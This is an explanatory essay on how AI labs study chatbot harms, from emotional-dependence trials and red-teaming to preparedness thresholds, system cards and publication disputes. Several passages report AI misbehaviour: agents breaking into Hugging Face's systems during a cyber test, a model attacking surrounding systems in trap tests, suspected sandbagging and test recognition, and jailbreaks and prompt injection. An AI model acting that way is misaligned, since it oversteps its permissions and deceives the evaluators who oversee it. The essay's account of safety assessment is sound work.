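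The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. At equal usage time, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. These advantages faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. All these effects were small, at about a tenth of a point or less on four- or five-point scales.

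People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This doesn't establish that heavy use harms people, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more, so loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it.

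The two studies produced different results on voice. In an early sample of real ChatGPT use, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in these signs, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. The most likely explanation is that people who want emotional contact choose to talk aloud. Without the trial, OpenAI could easily have concluded that voice makes people emotional, and might have spent months redesigning it.

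A larger trial came from outside the labs, from researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

Researchers made five versions of an open model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, which is a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. A steering vector gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily override it through conversation.

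At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But attachment increased over the month. Participants felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compared this with a pattern known from addiction research, in which people want something more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would develop the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

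People with warm and cold versions showed no detectable difference in loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. People who talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people in a separate study who had used the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

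Neither of these large trials had a group that did something else entirely, but a smaller one did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, or a large effect on a few of them.

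A month may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they had chosen for themselves whether to use the service. The year-long evidence is therefore weak, and researchers so far have good evidence about causes only over a month.

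### Adversarial testing for harmful content

Adversarial testers, or red-teamers, deliberately misuse a model, whereas volunteers in an experiment mostly behave well. Red-teamers try to make the model break the lab's rules on matters such as child safety, sexual content and dangerous instructions. They may disguise a request, build up to it over several messages or combine text with images. They report successful attacks to the people who can retrain the model or add a filter. Labs use similar methods to test for catastrophic capabilities, but content red-teamers look mainly for harms that an ordinary user could cause or suffer today.

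At Google, a group of specialists called the Content Adversarial Red Team does this work. It completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The exercises covered text, audio, images, video and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. The specialists improvise, and automated attacks then cover more variations than people could try by hand. Google has also formed a Novel AI Testing team for products such as advanced agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data.

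The number of exercises is impressive, but it doesn't show how many serious failures the testers found or how many of those Google fixed. A higher number next year could mean more thorough testing or just shorter exercises.

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible before any customer is hurt. It is a poor guide to how often the failure will happen, because an expert who spends an afternoon attacking a model behaves very differently from a typical user. Testers also find only the problems they think to look for. Usage studies help with both weaknesses. For instance, the translations of explicit text that Clio found are an obvious addition to the next round of tests. Red-teaming can also inform usage studies, as when OpenAI drew on its red-teaming of GPT-4o to design its classifiers for emotional use.

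### Four methods applied to emotional dependence

A lab would need all four methods, and staff with different training, to find out whether its chatbot makes people emotionally dependent.

A team measuring how much people depend on a chatbot would first have to define dependence. Minutes of use are easy to count, but by that measure a novelist who edits with the chatbot all day would seem more dependent than a lonely man who spends 20 minutes with it every night and panics when it is offline. Social scientists have better measures. In their trial, Fang and colleagues used one questionnaire to measure distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, and another to measure compulsive use.

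The team would then divide the question among the three layers, testing whether the model claims to miss people, whether users become upset without it and, much later, whether communities with many such users have fewer friendships.

For the usage study, engineers would have to turn the social scientists' idea into something a classifier can detect. In Sharma and colleagues' scale, mild attachment meant a pleasant routine, while severe attachment meant that users no longer knew who they were without the AI. Someone also has to check that the classifier's results match what users feel. Phang and colleagues compared their classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 people and found that those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often.

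OpenAI also followed the same heavy users for up to three months. Signs of emotional use held steady or fell in most of them and rose in a minority. OpenAI couldn't tell from the logs whether the chatbot had caused the rise or whether something else had, such as the death of a parent.

Red-teamers would pose as lonely users and try to get the model to discourage them from seeing friends or ending a conversation. They would have good reason to test voice as well as text. In Fang and colleagues' trial, a classifier judged that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, though the voice sometimes did so only by interrupting. Engineers could turn each successful attack into an automatic test for later models. But testers can't find out in a workday whether a model that begs them to stay would make anyone dependent on it.

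The lab would need an experiment for that. Engineers would build a warmer and a colder version, and social scientists would assign people at random, choose the questionnaires and watch for signs of distress. They should also test versions in between, because Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with a moderately warm model, not the warmest, and that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level. Nearly 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

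Suppose the lab's trial matched Kirk and colleagues' estimate of one extra person in 23. Neither the engineers nor the social scientists could tell from the data whether that was acceptable in a product most people enjoy. Policy staff would know what regulators expect, whether teenagers need different settings and what the company has already promised the public. They would also have to decide how the lab may study its customers. Phang and colleagues argued that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join, which rules out testing a warmer chatbot on a million people without their knowledge.

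Policy staff would then have to write the decision down as a rule precise enough to use. For example, "Avoid fostering dependence" is too vague to train a model on, but an engineer can train a model to follow "Don't discourage a user from ending the conversation," and a red-teamer can try to get the model to violate it.

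## How the teams assess long-run risks, and whether one team should do both

A lab can recruit volunteers to find out whether a warmer chatbot makes people dependent on it, but it can't run a similar trial to find out whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. There are also no past AI-assisted epidemics to count. Assessment teams therefore test for the abilities a model would need to contribute to such a disaster. For slower changes, such as the effect of AI on wages, they rely more on forecasts and scenarios.

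### From a route to harm to a capability threshold

The team first describes how AI could lead to harm, a step called threat modelling, and works out which ability the AI would need. It then builds a test for that ability, allows for what the test may miss, and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the lab defined in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose current version dates from 15 April 2025, applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. But it still used the same two levels, High and Critical, in a November 2026 assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

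| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Without human intervention, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
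| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

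For biology, the route at the High level starts with someone who has basic technical training and wants to make a known biological weapon. They can already find published research but may have no expert to explain why an experiment failed, so the dangerous ability is giving something close to expert advice, including help with troubleshooting.

OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If a lab instead compared each model only with the one before, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even if the whole series had made novices far more dangerous.

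A test has to match the ability it is meant to measure, which is hard to get right. OpenAI tested a model called Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100%. But the company worried about contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

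Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This was better evidence for the Critical level than a perfect score on known flaws, because that level's definition concerns unknown ones. But the threshold requires "many hardened real-world critical systems", so it still took some judgement to generalize from one browser and one operating system.

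Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, but problems that make it look less capable are worse for a safety test. Testers may not find the right instructions, or may not give the model tools that a determined attacker would build. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

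This rule follows from what the tests can show. A model that fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one, so a low score can rule out a danger. A high score can't confirm the danger, because the real task may contain obstacles that the test leaves out. After a high score, the company turns to slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with those models, separates the biological tests for the High level from those for the Critical level.

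However, a low score proves little if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and did slightly worse on the High-level biological tests, and he worried about sandbagging. The worse results may have an innocent explanation, such as chance, but a score that gives only a lower bound on ability isn't much use when nobody knows how much higher the true ability is.

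*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, raises concerns about the thresholds, particularly those for cybersecurity, because cybersecurity is the only area that triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. Setting a cyber threshold too high would therefore delay those safeguards as well as the cybersecurity ones. The commentary also points out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In the 2025 text, the company promised to halt development of any model with such capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

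### Slower changes to society

OpenAI uses this method for only some large dangers. To track a capability under the framework, OpenAI must be able to measure it and see a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. A gradual loss of trust in the news would probably fail these criteria, even if it did enormous damage over 20 years, because it is hard to measure and doesn't happen all at once.

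Persuasion, for example, was on the Preparedness team's list of dangers in 2023, but OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle it elsewhere, partly through rules for its models' behaviour and limits on political campaigning. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought the risk back as harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for it. The company argues that monitoring after release will often work better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That seems right, because an influence operation depends on many accounts and an audience, which a test of the model alone doesn't include.

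Forecasts of AI progress help a team decide when to start preparing. One sign that AI has reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that developing a new generation of model takes about four weeks, down from about 20 weeks for similar progress in 2024, and that this pace lasts several months. A team could confirm this only after months of faster progress, so it needs forecasts to prepare earlier. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

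A well-known forecast comes from METR, the nonprofit that took part in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and worked out the length of task that each AI model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from a one-hour task to a month of work, about 167 hours, requires between seven and eight doublings. That would take a little over four years at seven months per doubling, or about two and a half years if the doubling time fell to four months.

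A lab could use such a calculation to decide when to start building a safeguard that will take two years. The trend is less useful for predicting effects on society, because the tasks were tidy and had a clear way to score them. A model that can finish a month-long programming task may still be poor at running a department.

Economists more often use scenarios, which don't require them to predict what will happen. Anton Korinek, who joined the Anthropic Institute in 2026, wrote *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) with Donghyun Suh. They treated human work as a set of small tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it.

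Wages can also fall before then, if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up the capital that makes workers productive. A lab's economists can watch for this by tracking which tasks people hand over to AI, as Anthropic's economists already do, and comparing the pace with that of investment.

Ethical foresight means working out what would change if many people used a product that only partly exists. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, considered AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, at a time when chatbots mostly answered questions. They argued that a well-behaved assistant has to balance the claims of its user, its developer and society. For example, an assistant that does whatever its user wants may harm other people, and one that serves its developer too well may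 steer users towards things they don't need.

Some problems appear only when many people have assistants. Suppose every assistant in a city books tables at three restaurants and cancels two of them an hour before dinner. Each user gets a better choice, but the restaurants can no longer plan. A team that tested one assistant with one user would find nothing wrong. Foresight can produce a long list of such problems without showing which are likely, so it works best as a source of ideas for what to measure later.

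### Checking claims about events that haven't happened

A team can check parts of an argument about an unprecedented disaster, even though it can't check the probability by counting past cases. Suppose it estimates the number of AI-assisted biological attacks by multiplying the number of people who would try by the chance that a model enables each of them to succeed. Good tests can narrow the estimate of that chance. But if there might be 10 would-be attackers or 100, even perfect tests would leave the number of attacks uncertain by a factor of ten.

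This is a strong reason to set thresholds on abilities, which a lab can test, rather than on the probability of disaster. OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but its published levels describe abilities without giving probabilities.

Teams also use near misses to check models. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers then built traps from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve its task. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

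If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an agent that runs a million times a day would misbehave about 30,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, which is doubtful for models that often recognise a test.

A team can also write down in advance what would prove it wrong. OpenAI has committed to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. For instance, if the reasoning depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, a widely shared way to get past the filter would invalidate it. Staff would know to look for one, and to reopen the decision if they found it.

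OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes making a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Other dangerous industries already use such arguments. The company described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that AI would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers also have decades of records about how parts fail.

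Forecasts are easier to check once the date has passed. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for rare disasters. If nothing happens, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave 0.1% scores 0.000001. The scores are almost identical, although one forecaster thought the danger ten times as great. A good record on ordinary questions is indirect evidence that a forecaster can be trusted about catastrophes. Ethical warnings are also hard to score, because a company that heeds a warning may prevent the harm, which makes the warning look mistaken.

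### The case for combining the work, and the case against

In 2019, Miles Brundage complained that people had exaggerated the split between near-term and long-run work. Prunkl and Whittlestone made a more careful version of this argument in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), saying that the two labels mix up four separate distinctions. Researchers may differ over whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems, whether to look at immediate or distant effects, how certain an effect must be before it deserves attention, and whether to prioritize the most extreme effects.

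A problem is often near-term by one of these distinctions and long-term by another. A major cyberattack using GPT-6.2 Astra would be extreme, but the model is already on the market and the attack could happen tomorrow. Emotional dependence involves today's chatbots, but its effects on friendship could take decades to appear. If a lab assigns "current harms" to one team and "future risks" to another, neither may take responsibility for such a problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say which distinction they meant, and expected that to reveal more opportunities to work together.

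In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that smaller harms could accumulate and interact to cause an existential catastrophe. She considers this possible as well as the sudden event people usually picture, such as a superintelligent system taking control. A society might survive manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic instability or loss of trust individually, but together they might leave it too weak to withstand a shock it would once have got through.

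If she is right, a study of how chatbots distort people's beliefs is also evidence about existential risk, and a catastrophe team that never reads it is missing warnings. OpenAI's criteria would suit this kind of danger poorly, because they assess each capability separately and favour harms that happen suddenly. But almost any harm could contribute to a general weakening of society, so a team that took the idea literally would have no way to choose what to work on. It would need a measure of how the harms reinforce one another, which is much harder to build than a test of whether a model can write an exploit.

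One argument for specialised teams is that the work requires different skills. Someone who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work probably can't design a good questionnaire on loneliness, and few people have time to master both. Some of the work also needs people with security clearance, because, as OpenAI notes, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. And a team that has to test every new model before launch will keep postponing a year-long study of its users.

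In a combined team, a harm that is already causing complaints and lawsuits could also easily draw attention away from one that has never happened. OpenAI says it sets a very high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Critics on the other side argue that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this as a "distraction argument". Because the concern is about budgets, a separate near-term team with its own money would address it at least as well as a merger, and would also protect the catastrophe specialists from being crowded out.

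Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers that ethicists' recommendations are often too vague to build into a system. Here the case for working together is stronger, because an ethicist working beside an engineer can help her turn a demand for "justice" into a rule she can test. They suggest that each field could also use the other's methods. For example, safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings could help with audits for bias, and ethicists' methods for involving the public in design could help decide whose values a supervised AI should follow.

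On balance, it makes sense to have specialists run their own tests and then combine the evidence, so a biologist doesn't need to run wellbeing trials. But OpenAI plans to catch manipulation mainly through monitoring, so the people assessing risks to elections need to work with those who study everyday use. Someone also has to be responsible for harms that fit neither list, which a lab can arrange without putting everyone under one manager.

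### How far apart the two groups publish

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

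They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. They counted 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5% of the total, used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The share of links within the same field was 73.5% among those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so much separation.

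But 51% of those 4,564 regular authors had keywords from both lists in their records. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one group. Either choice would hide some of the people who work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connections are fragile is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. (They refer to 5% of papers in the abstract, but the results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people having very many co-authors, and little of it comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

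They also measured distance between researchers, with similar results. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the network was labelled at random. That gap is real, but only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so ethics researchers were, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Ethics research may simply be more scattered.

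None of this reveals much about teams inside companies. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the words in their papers, not by employer, and they excluded preprints and company technical reports, which is where labs publish much of their work. Co-authorship also misses most of what colleagues do for each other. Anthropic's Societal Impacts researchers and its trust and safety staff worked closely together on election misuse without needing to write a conference paper. A lab's paper can also list many authors, some of whom barely spoke to each other. To find out whether a lab's wellbeing researchers influence its catastrophe tests, someone would have to interview both groups or see who commented on a threat model before the company approved it.

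## What the teams produce and who decides what is published

Most of what an assessment team writes, including its comments on threat models, never leaves the company. Managers read its launch recommendations and risk memos. The public gets system cards, risk reports, research papers and datasets, often after the company has made the decisions they describe.

### Reports for managers

Of the teams' outputs, launch recommendations are tied most directly to release decisions. The people who tested the model, or reviewers who collect their results, write them while the company can still delay the launch or add a safeguard. At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google, and other reviewers look at products built on the models. Because its readers can act on it, a recommendation can be as specific as turning off one feature for teenagers.

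Outsiders seldom see such documents, but SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, has published the dates of its work for OpenAI. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published a summary on 2 December.

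OpenAI received the preliminary findings early enough to act on them. When SecureBio tested an early version with its separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused, so the filters would probably have stopped ordinary users from getting this help even without the update. But the public summary appeared two weeks after the model went on sale, too late to have prompted a fix before release.

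Memos about slower dangers have no launch deadline. Google has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet, which advises on the long-term effects of AGI. In September 2025 Google researchers wrote about AI agents that trade with one another too fast for people to supervise. The council would be a natural audience for such a warning, and could recommend more research or a change of strategy. But because no product launch depends on its answer, it could also easily put the subject off until its next meeting.

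### System cards and risk reports

Many teams contribute to a system card, and someone has to combine their results into one document. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised the company's culture. The card is due when the model comes out. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Because of that timing, a card can't change the launch it describes, but a hospital can use it to decide whether to buy the model, and a regulator can compare it with what the company promised. Some laws now require parts of this disclosure. A card can also inform the next launch. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and wrote in the model's card that it would use the findings to inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards.

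By September 2026 the company was selling a successor in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable, the one for general use, won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. To show what a Fable user can get the model to do, Anthropic therefore has to test the safeguards as well as the underlying model.

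A system card covers a new model, whereas a risk report covers all of a company's models together. When Anthropic adopted a new version of its frontier safety framework in February 2026, it introduced regular risk reports and said it would publish one every three to six months. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, explains that the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic has to discuss how a significantly more capable new model affects the previous risk report.

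This kind of report can inform decisions beyond a single launch, such as whether the company's security is still good enough for the models it already has. It would also be the right place to discuss dangers from several models working together. Google publishes a narrower kind of report. In the one for Gemini 3, it explained how it had tested the model against the company's capability thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy.

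### Inside one system card

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, shows how many kinds of specialist a lab needs. It starts with whether the model responds safely to difficult requests, including those from users under 18. Policy and child safety staff have to decide what a safe response is before engineers can test for one. Security specialists are the obvious people to test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

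The health section requires medical expertise. For HealthBench, one of its tests, 262 physicians helped OpenAI write the criteria for a good answer. Another test uses simulated users to have difficult conversations with the model about mental health. Machine learning researchers are best suited to the sections on whether the model deceives people or ignores restrictions, and the UK AI Security Institute and the company Apollo Research contributed outside tests. A later section, on catastrophic risks, draws on biologists and cybersecurity experts.

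OpenAI gave about 50 of the first 70 pages to the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it, for instance by reading its reasoning. It gave less than three to health, including mental health. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, because a short table can summarise months of work by doctors. But a reader would still learn far less about how the model affects vulnerable people than about whether it might evade a monitor.

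In the card's nine sections before the one on catastrophic risks, no heading concerns discrimination, jobs or the effects of using the model for months. OpenAI may have tested for discrimination under a broader heading. It couldn't have known the effects of using a new model for months, but it could have reported what it had learned from older ones. It did something similar for factual errors, testing the new model on cases that users had flagged. Economists and social scientists seem to have contributed little to the card, though OpenAI employs both.

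A card can also change after publication. Six days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. It also explained how its traps for misbehaving agents related to that training and to the break-in at Hugging Face, and added that not observing failures didn't establish that the model was reliable across settings. A model that has trained on situations similar to those in a test may behave well there without being trustworthy elsewhere, so people who had read only the first version could easily have given too much weight to Astra's perfect record on the traps.

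Even a long card may not explain how test results led to a decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, raised this problem about Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The biology section describes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

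Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether 30 days would be acceptable if 15 is, and Anthropic could keep accepting slightly higher numbers with each new model. He disagreed with the company's decision on a threshold for AI autonomy, because METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. So a card can contain enough evidence for an outsider to dispute a decision without containing the rule the company used to make it.

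### Papers, datasets and evidence for policymakers

Researchers write papers mainly for other researchers, and a paper is due when the work is finished or a conference deadline arrives. Papers usually influence products slowly and indirectly. For example, in November 2025 Google published the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests of how accurately language models answer questions about images, long documents and other material. A rival can run the same tests before choosing which version of its own model to launch. Google also writes for practitioners, as in a guide for mental health organisations on using AI, written with Grand Challenges Canada and the McKinsey Health Institute.

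The best-known dataset from an assessment team is probably the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Clio was used to match people's requests with a US government database of each occupation's tasks. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Claude worked alongside the user in 57% of conversations, for example by helping to improve a draft, and did the task with little user involvement in the other 43%.

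Anthropic releases data with the reports, so outside economists can do their own analysis. The series has also become more detailed. For *Cadences*, a 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations hour by hour for the first time to find out when people use Claude and what they produce with it. *Cadences* also covers how users thought AI was affecting their work.

The Index can show an employer or a government which tasks people hand over to AI first, but not who has lost a job. If Claude drafts a contract, the user might be a lawyer saving an hour, someone who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, or a student doing an exercise, and each case would affect the market for lawyers differently. The Index also covers only one company's customers, who may be more interested in programming than people who use other chatbots.

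Policymakers usually need something shorter, in time for a hearing or before a consultation closes. Policy staff can prepare it from the researchers' results. Anthropic also planned to hire a small group of analysts at its Institute to pull the research together and publicise it.

One of the Index reports is about how Canada uses Claude. A Canadian minister with a retraining budget could use the report to choose which occupations to look at first, but would want national employment statistics before spending anything. The minister would also have to trust that Anthropic would have published the results even if they had been embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know what a company has held back.

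### Disputes over what staff may publish

Most of the evidence on what companies hold back comes from leaks and former employees. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review that year for research on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

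Reuters also reported on changes to a paper about systems that recommend content to users. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The authors removed all references to Google's products, including YouTube. The draft had warned of disinformation and political polarisation, while the published version emphasised that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Reuters had seen a draft and some of the correspondence, so its account doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

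Three weeks before that report, Timnit Gebru had left Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team. She had written a paper with academics and Google colleagues, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It argued that very large language models used a lot of energy and absorbed biases from internet text, and that readers could mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including being told who had objected, and said that if they weren't met she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

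Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher at the time, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard.

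Academic reviewers accepted the paper for a conference the following March. Their decision suggests that any gaps in the paper weren't serious enough to justify withdrawing it, though Dean's criticisms may still have been right, since good conferences accept papers with gaps. Dean defended Google's support for ethics research and said the company was working on its review process, because too many checks could become cumbersome. In February 2021 Google told staff that it would change how it reviewed their papers.

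Google DeepMind's reported motive for restricting publication in 2025 was mainly competition. Heikkilä and Morris wrote in the Financial Times that April that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Scientists often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One employee told them the lab had blocked research showing Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

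Delaying a paper on a training method does the public little harm. A delay is more serious for a finding about the safety of a model in use, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the finding is published. But the claim about Gemini comes from one person, and the embargo seems to have been meant to protect technical secrets, so it's hard to tell how often it affected assessment work.

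Publication counts are consistent with tighter control. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024 across the organisations they studied, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cited the newspaper's report as one possible reason, and thought the lab's shift from pure research to running the Gemini product probably contributed too. That shift could have reduced publication without anyone blocking a paper.

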